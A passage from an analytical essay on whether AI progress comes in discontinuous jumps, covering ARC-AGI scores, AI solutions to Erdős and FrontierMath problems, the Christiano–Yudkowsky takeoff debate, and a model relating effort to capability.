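| November 2026 | GPT-6.2, 95.8% | GPT-6.2, 100% |

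On ARC-AGI-2, general models overtook the contest entrants. The 2025 contest winner scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, while ARC Prize (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle.

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because test conditions affect the results so much. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for the standard set-up and 99.9% for OpenAI's own, and again describes the result as a step-function change.

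Measured in years of progress, scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 rose more smoothly than general models' scores did on ARC-AGI-1. The largest jump on ARC-AGI-2 came in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro raised the record from 17.6% to 31.1%, about half a year ahead of trend. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 beat the previous record of 7.8% by about ten months of progress. GPT-6 Astra's two scores were roughly three and eight months ahead.

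Before Gemini 3 Pro, scores on ARC-AGI-2 were rising by about 26 points a year, so a ten-year discontinuity would have required a gain of more than 260 points on a scale that ends at 100. When scores are rising this fast, no result can count as a substantial discontinuity, however abrupt it looks on a graph.

Attention from laboratories may still have made the recorded progress more gradual, since several companies were testing new models every few months. It may also have made the scores less meaningful. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suspect that models had seen a lot of ARC-like data in training. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, though the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

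The ARC-AGI organisers choose tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so AI scores on every new version start near zero. A steep rise from there is partly a result of how the tasks were chosen.

### Mathematics problems with effort ratings

A single unsolved mathematics problem has no score that can improve gradually, so AI Impacts' rule does not apply to it. There may still be a record of past attempts by mathematicians, often over decades, but AI developers had hardly tried these problems before 2025.

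The research group Epoch AI built a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which grew from 14 problems in early 2026 to 50 by the end of July. A computer program can check a proposed solution to each problem. The mathematician who contributes a problem estimates how many others have seriously attempted it. These estimates range from 2–4 people to 50–100, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*.

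Contributors also guess how long the mathematician best suited to the problem would have to work on it full time to have an even chance of solving it. These guesses range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Mathematicians warned that the guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise", so the number of attempts is probably more useful. A separate rating of importance has four levels: moderately interesting, solid result, major advance and breakthrough.

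In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Brian had rated it moderately interesting, and he and Larson had tried several times to prove it without success. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two enthusiasts in their early twenties, with getting the solution from the model. When Epoch AI then ran its own tests, models from three companies solved it at least some of the time.

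Epoch AI later decided that the problem had not been notable enough to include. *About FrontierMath* requires a problem to be at least ten years old and to have been worked on by at least two independent teams, so a conjecture from 2019 was too recent. Earlier in March, Epoch AI had also removed a problem that AI had solved, because no solution to it would have been publishable in its own right.

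Two much better-known problems followed in August. One asks for a polynomial whose roots have the symmetries of the group M23, and its contributor had rated a solution as a major advance. Epoch AI initially marked it as solved by humans because the team that solved it could not clearly separate its own ideas from the AI's. The other asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Three people and Anthropic's model Claude solved it, and Epoch AI provisionally credited the solution to AI.

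The first solutions were to minor problems, and a major advance came about five months later. This fits the idea that neglected problems are solved first, but the pattern is based on only four problems. The two easiest, which are the best examples of neglect, are no longer on the list, so a count of solutions from the current list would miss them.

Epoch AI also has a rule for problems that ask for a better example than the best one known. It retires the problem once somebody breaks the record, because few people will have tried to beat the new record, so the next improvement would be hard to interpret.

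### Obscure and famous Erdős problems

The best support for the low-effort explanation comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left well over a thousand questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the site listed 1,217 problems by September 2026, of which 652 were still open.

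Some problems marked "open" on this list had already been solved, so the label did not always mean that people had tried and failed. On Christmas Day 2025, Barreto announced an AI solution to problem 333, and within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, a team led by Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that an AI search through 700 supposedly open conjectures had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

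Barreto and Price had a genuine success that month with problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. More successes followed, mostly from hobbyists and students using public models. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure until the website popularized them, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. A competent mathematician with a free month might have solved some of them at any time.

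The same explanation does not work for the unit distance problem. In 1946 Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had written many papers on it. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Bloom names two other famous Erdős problems, numbers 146 and 183, that AI has solved.

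Neglect explains the results at the end of the year even less well. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls it one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI released an AI disproof in November. In the same month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and has carried a million-dollar prize since 2000.

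In December Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with a five-page counterexample, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026). The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself.

A weaker version of the low-effort explanation is that people had worked hard on these problems but neglected the approach that succeeded. This is plausible for the unit distance problem, because most mathematicians believed the conjecture and presumably spent little time trying to refute it. It is less convincing for the invariant subspace problem, because mathematicians had already built counterexamples in other kinds of space, and for the Riemann hypothesis, which turned out to be true, as most experts expected. AI can therefore solve problems that weren't neglected, although neglect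 probably explains many of the early successes.

### Failed attempts and the order of solutions

One reason to expect AI to solve neglected problems first, even if it is no better suited to them, is that a problem with few failed attempts may still be easy. Suppose half of all problems are easy, in the sense that each serious attempt has a 10% chance of solving them, and the other half are out of reach of current methods. After three failed attempts, an easy problem has a 73% chance of still being open, so about 42% of the problems still open are easy. After 75 failed attempts, fewer than one in a thousand of the problems still open are easy.

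The calculation treats attempts as independent, which they seldom are. Mathematicians learn the same techniques and often share a belief about which way a conjecture will turn out, so 75 people may all have made essentially the same attempt. That would help explain how a model could quickly solve a problem that had defeated many experts.

Problem 74 on Bloom's site may be an example. The question is whether certain networks that are very close to being two-colourable can still need infinitely many colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that they could, however close to two-colourable they were. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in all six of its attempts, one of which cost only $47, and the argument is elementary.

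That result comes from the best controlled test of heavily studied problems so far. In August 2026, Bloom chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty, most of which had received much attention. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom raised the total to five by using larger budgets and repeated attempts, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the five, a conjecture about sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums, dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. GPT-6 Astra disproved it in two of four attempts. But all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures failed, so the model still could not solve most well-studied problems.

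Companies rarely include this information in their announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that people announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Epoch AI itself stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its open-problems site in June. If laboratories tried hundreds of famous problems and announced only the few they solved, those solutions would be weak evidence of how well AI handles a typical famous problem.

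The people making the attempts also changed. Hobbyists using public models produced most of the early solutions, working through batches of lesser-known problems. From May onwards, the most important results came from companies with stronger internal models and good reason to choose famous problems. The order in which problems were solved, from obscure to famous, could therefore reflect better models and different choices of problem as much as differences in prior effort.

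Separating these causes would require testing the same model with the same budget on two sets of problems, one neglected and one heavily studied. The closest thing to a neglected set is the 353 Erdős statements in a DeepMind test from May 2026, of which an AI agent resolved 9, or 2.5%. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of Bloom's much harder list with one attempt per problem. The similarity means little, because DeepMind used a different system months earlier, and its 353 statements included variants and parts of problems. Bloom counts only four of the problems behind DeepMind's nine results as unambiguously solved.

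## Discontinuity, start of a trend, or neither: the arguments

Better records would settle some of these cases, but not the whole argument over how to classify them. Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the same Go ratings, but Christiano saw a large laboratory entering a small field, while Yudkowsky saw a warning about AI in general.

### Counting the jump whatever paid for it

The argument for calling a first serious attempt a discontinuity is that the jump happened. At the start of 2017 no program could beat a professional at one-on-one Dota 2, and by the end of August one could. People who had expected the old bots to improve slowly were wrong, whether the jump came from a new idea or more money. AI Impacts counts jumps this way, including expensive ones such as the first nuclear weapons and the Great Eastern.

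Yudkowsky adds that a technology can develop gradually and still have sudden effects. The first nuclear reactor was very close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did, but earlier nuclear experiments had produced little power. He also argues that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. People looking back can nearly always find a precursor, but they couldn't necessarily have used it to predict what came next.

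The reply is that the cause matters for predicting the next jump. If money caused the last one, a similar jump requires somebody to raise spending by a similar factor. In an online debate about whether the language model GPT-3 was a discontinuity, one participant wanted to separate jumps in investment from jumps in technology because forecasters can estimate how much anyone is likely to spend. Christiano makes a related point about the atomic bomb, which came from one of the biggest investors in weapons rather than an outsider. By his figures, the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

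A first serious attempt therefore belongs in a history of what AI could do and when. But unless someone can separate the effect of the method from that of the spending, the size of the jump in years is weak evidence of how often new AI methods do better than the effort put into them would predict.

### Calling the result the first point of a trend

Calculating a rate of progress requires at least two earlier measurements, and one-on-one Dota had only one. On this view, measurement of the trend begins with the new result. DQN is the best example, because forecasters could successfully extrapolate the Atari trend after DQN but not before it.

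Christiano expects new approaches to follow a similar pattern. He thinks they usually start out worse than the existing approach, improve faster and eventually overtake it, after which the record rises more quickly for a while. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies a related idea to recent language models. It attributes their progress to two technologies, the base model and trained reasoning, and assumes that a new technology improves very rapidly when it first appears. In the paper's model, exponential progress continues only while breakthroughs keep arriving.

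In Grace's data, 14 of the 15 trends with a sharp change of rate had a discontinuity at the same time as such a change. This seems to support the first-point reading, but part of the association comes from the counting rule, because a sharp enough change of rate registers as a discontinuity by itself. Suppose a record has been rising by one unit a year and switches to 20 units a year, without any extra jump. A year later it is 20 units higher, which is 20 years of progress at the old rate, so the change counts as a 19-year discontinuity under the rule.

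The association is also weaker in the other direction, since a jump makes a faster trend more likely but doesn't guarantee one. About 20 of the 38 trends had at least one substantial discontinuity, so in about six of them no discontinuity came with a sharp change of rate.

The bigger practical problem is that this verdict depends on later results, so it is no use to someone who has to respond to a surprising result when it appears. Nobody could tell in April 2019 whether OpenAI Five would have successors, and more than seven years later it still has no public ones.

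### Leaving out records that few people had tried for

Christiano expects smooth progress because a problem worth a lot of money usually has many people working on it, and he thinks a giant jump is unlikely when many people are making slow, steady progress. In his view, AlphaGo jumped because the Go record passed from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and a field needs far less than trillions of dollars of investment to avoid such a jump.

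On this view, a first serious attempt is almost no evidence about a crowded field. AI Impacts applied a similar test to AlphaZero, which learned several board games with the same system. Some people had called it a discontinuity in playing many games. AI Impacts would treat such jumps as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, only if people had already put some effort into improving the metric.

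AI Impacts also considers whether a new technology can "start high", scoring impressively on a metric from the outset because nothing came before it. The first aeroplane, for example, was already 40 feet wide. AI Impacts argues that such metrics tend to be unimportant. If people cared about the result, they would have pursued it by other means, and a broader, older measure would jump too. For example, an AI that suddenly transformed the economy would also cause a jump in how well people can turn resources into profit.

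This is probably the best reason for leaving Dota out of a count of discontinuities, since no broader measure that people had long been trying to improve seems to have jumped when OpenAI's programs appeared. It is a weaker reason for leaving out Go, because programmers had been trying to write strong Go programs for decades.

### An illustrative model of effort

A small calculation shows how a surge of effort can produce a discontinuity by itself. The numbers are invented. Suppose a program's strength depends only on the effort behind it, with staff and computing power counted together:

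strength = 300 × log₁₀(effort) + a constant.

Suppose each tenfold rise in effort adds 300 Elo points, so each doubling adds about 90. If effort doubles every four years, programs gain about 23 points a year. If a large company then raises effort a hundredfold within a year, strength rises by 600 points, equal to 26.6 years of progress at the old rate. The rule subtracts the year that passed and gives a discontinuity of about 26 years, even though the relation between effort and strength never changed.

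The choice of 300 points makes no difference to the answer, because a larger figure would raise the jump and the earlier rate in the same proportion. What remains is

size of the jump = doubling time of effort × log₂(rise in effort) − years elapsed.

| Effort had been doubling every | Earlier rate (Elo a year) | Jump from a hundredfold rise in one year | One-year rise needed for a ten-year discontinuity |
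|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9 | 65 years | 2-fold |
| 4 years | 23 | 26 years | 7-fold |
| 1 year | 90 | 6 years | 2,000-fold |
| 6 months | 181 | 2 years | 4-million-fold |

A neglected benchmark belongs near the top of the table, where one well-funded team can easily produce a substantial discontinuity. In a field whose effort already doubles every year, the same team would need 2,000 times the previous effort to produce one. A participant in the GPT-3 debate made a similar calculation for a secret $1 trillion national project, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, and found that even this ten-thousandfold increase equaled slightly under four years of progress at the pace of the time.

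To distinguish a surge from a real break, a researcher would have to plot strength against effort instead of dates. That requires staff, computing and spending figures for both the old programs and the new one, at two or more levels of effort. If the new program were 900 points stronger when the model predicted 600, the extra 300 points would be a real break, equal to the gain from another tenfold rise in effort with the old method.

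Experiments can supply some of this evidence. Running the new program with the old amount of computing power shows how much of its lead remains, as DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on small machines did. Giving the old method more resources shows how much further it could have improved. Liang and colleagues came close to this when they trained improved linear learners for as many frames as DQN. But these tests can't remove the effect of human effort, because AlphaGo still contains its developers' ideas when it runs on one graphics processor instead of 280.

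Later results also help distinguish a one-time jump from the start of a faster trend. If effort resumes doubling every four years from its new level, then under the model, progress should return to 23 points a year. A lasting faster rate would mean that effort kept growing faster or that its relation to strength had changed. Noisy scores can hide such a change for a long time. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities, increasing the noise eightfold made the acceleration take about four times as long to detect.

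### Google DeepMind's assumption about inputs

The distinction between time and effort matters for safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach, which assumes that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. The approach makes no such assumption about progress per calendar year, so the 26-year discontinuity in the model above is compatible with it.

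They need it because they plan to test safety methods on each generation of AI before the next one arrives. They can accept some sudden improvements, as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a program that suddenly mastered one video game would be a large but narrow improvement.

Part of their argument concerns fields that receive a lot of effort. AI research has thousands of workers and costs billions of dollars a year, so it splits into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If different solutions can replace each other, their ups and downs partly cancel out. For example, if the yearly gains of 100 equal, independent teams each vary by 50% around the average, their combined gain varies by only 5%. Researchers also tend to make the easy improvements first.

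Shah and colleagues cite the AI Impacts collection as historical evidence and describe it as covering metrics that people were optimising. That isn't true of the whole collection, which includes records, such as Columbus's, that nobody was trying to break. Grace's figures suggest that large robust discontinuities are rare, at about one per thousand years of a trend, but these discontinuities also account for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The figures can't show whether such discontinuities are less common in crowded fields.

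Shah and colleagues cite more direct evidence from AI itself. One study predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when training computation rose tenfold, and another predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one point using a twentieth of the computation. Twenty points is a wide margin, but these results concern general ability, which the assumption covers. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a score went from chance to above 90% in one step. Their two examples, GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, each involved roughly ten times as much computation or more.

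Some apparent jumps come from the way a test is scored. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of an underlying score that rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's scale. If the benchmark reports only whether that score is above a pass mark, the result jumps from 0 to 1. But Shah and colleagues concede that people often care about passing, and that choosing a smoother measure after seeing the jump may be hindsight. Yudkowsky made the same complaint about measuring Go in stones.

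Researchers still disagree about how predictable individual abilities are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites models' sudden improvement at adding large numbers once prompted to work step by step. Shah and colleagues accept that a new way of using existing models could bring larger jumps than studies of scale suggest. For example, OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled a model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without new training. Shah and colleagues' assumption seems much more likely to hold for broad averages than for any particular task.

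### How widely to draw the field

A commenter on the published conversations between Christiano and Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight before the Wright brothers, but more were working on flight if balloons and airships count. A successful start-up may be the only company working on its problem but belong to a crowded software industry. The choice of boundary can change how a case is classified, as it did for StarCraft.

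Christiano replied that his expectation also applies to very broad tasks. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology suddenly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care about a lot, even something as general as making money. He accepts that this happens sometimes, but thinks it accounts for a minority of progress.

Another commenter suggested that progress should be jumpier in narrow fields than in broad ones, because the ups and downs of a broad field's parts average out. The objector found this helpful but asked how to weight the parts. The Manhattan Project might look like a modest jump in an average over all military technologies, even though the weapon it produced had an outsized effect. If a few technologies matter far more than the rest, even a broad average can jump.

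It makes sense to choose the boundary based on how the answer will be used. Someone worried about AI's effects on the economy needs a broad measure of useful work, which a leap in one video game would hardly affect. Someone worried about a single dangerous ability needs a narrow measure, for which Christiano's argument is less reassuring.

### Diagnosing neglect after the fact

Critics may also suspect that people call a field neglected only after its progress has jumped. An exchange in November 2021 tested this suspicion. EfficientZero had just set a record on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows only a little practice on each game. Yudkowsky thought that the result, if true, might falsify Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into the earlier program MuZero.

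Christiano asked whether anyone had designed MuZero to learn from so little practice, how quickly scores had been rising and how much work had gone into the benchmark. MuZero had never held the benchmark's record, and the previous best program, SPR, came from a much smaller academic group. The researcher Gwern estimated that EfficientZero needed about a quarter as much practice as MuZero to perform equally well, and Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains. DeepMind then published a similar method and barely mentioned learning Atari from little practice.

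Yudkowsky conceded to Christiano that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software. The concession shows little, because Gwern's figure came from extending a graph and nobody had measured the gain properly. But Christiano's appeal to neglect was more than an excuse, because his questions had factual answers. He also said that a comparable failed effort by DeepMind would have counted against him, and that he would then have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress.

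The best protection is to record prior effort before anyone knows the result. Epoch AI does this by estimating how many mathematicians have tried each open problem, but most game benchmarks have no similar record.

### Private projects and neglected approaches

Christiano accepts that private work can make progress look abrupt. A company might put 20 person-years into a project before announcing anything, so its staff see gradual progress while outsiders see a jump, as with OpenAI Five. In 2021 he thought this was becoming less common. The 2026 mathematical results from unreleased models suggest that it still happens, at least for people outside the companies.

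A harder objection is that the decisive future technology could itself be neglected. Yudkowsky said that if EfficientZero had been a huge jump and Christiano had explained it by a lack of effort, then the approach that leads to AGI might also be one that few people had worked on since an early prototype. The commenter who raised the boundary problem described a "Technology X" invented by a small group within AI, which people could afterwards call uncrowded even though AI as a whole was crowded.

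Christiano answered that the same story would apply to solar panels, fusion reactors or semiconductors, so if it were common, abrupt progress should be common in the history of technology. He also thinks that a new approach in a small area may go unnoticed until it overtakes the old one, while in a large area people usually notice it earlier and invest heavily while it is still worse. Forecasters can then track both approaches before the new one overtakes the old. Another commenter expected at least three years' warning that a new technology would be the one to reach transformative AI.

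The objector was not convinced that this makes the future predictable, because a technology passes from an idea to a laboratory demonstration and then to a product, and it could become dangerous before it makes much money. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years, though unlikely within five. His argument makes a sudden change less likely, but he still put about 30% on a takeoff in which the world economy doubles in one year without first doubling over four.

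### Lumpy discoveries and total effort

One commenter proposed that how jumpy a field's progress is depends on the total effort going into finding discoveries and on how lumpy the available discoveries are, meaning how much of the possible progress comes in a few large pieces. More effort should make progress smoother if the lumpiness stays the same. But if the discoveries are lumpy enough, progress could be abrupt even with a large share of the world's output going into AI.

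The objector asked why more people would make progress smoother rather than faster. Perhaps the causation is reversed, and many people join a field because it offers plenty of small, profitable improvements. A crowded field would then be evidence about the discoveries available now, but much weaker evidence about those still to come.

The counting rule gives a partial answer. Extra effort raises the usual rate of progress, so a discovery that adds 200 Elo points counts as fewer years of progress, even though the gain in ability is just as large.

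Lumpiness is the harder factor to measure. Even in a crowded field with a long record, a rare large discovery may not have happened yet. Neglected benchmarks are even less informative, because their jumps combine the effects of new ideas and sudden increases in effort.

### Expecting jumps in heavily funded AI

If first serious attempts count as discontinuities, AI's history contains more sudden jumps than the smooth record of computer chess suggests. It would still be a mistake to expect jumps as often from general-purpose models. A team can put a hundred times the previous effort into an obscure game, but hardly anyone can do that in a field that already spends billions of dollars a year. These cases are more useful for predicting what happens when a well-funded laboratory takes on a neglected task.

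Treating first serious attempts as the first points of a trend raises a different concern, that a new approach may bring a lasting change in the rate of progress. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) states that model capability has improved predictably with computation and data for six years. That is good evidence about the current approach, but a successor could have its own, steeper curve. Forecasters would benefit from watching for new methods that are still worse than the best models but improving faster.

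If the cases are neither discontinuities nor the start of trends, they have no bearing on the argument, and expectations have to rest on evidence from crowded fields. That evidence favours fairly smooth growth in general ability as inputs rise, but it doesn't show that inputs will rise smoothly. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

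AI systems that do AI research could have a similar effect without the same rise in spending. Shah and colleagues expect that automated research might cause a large jump in progress relative to calendar time, while their assumption about inputs still holds. In the model above, if a field's effort had been doubling every year and then rose a hundredfold in one year, the field would gain 600 Elo points. Under the counting rule, that gain would be less than six years ahead of trend, too little for a substantial discontinuity, although people would have had only a year to prepare.
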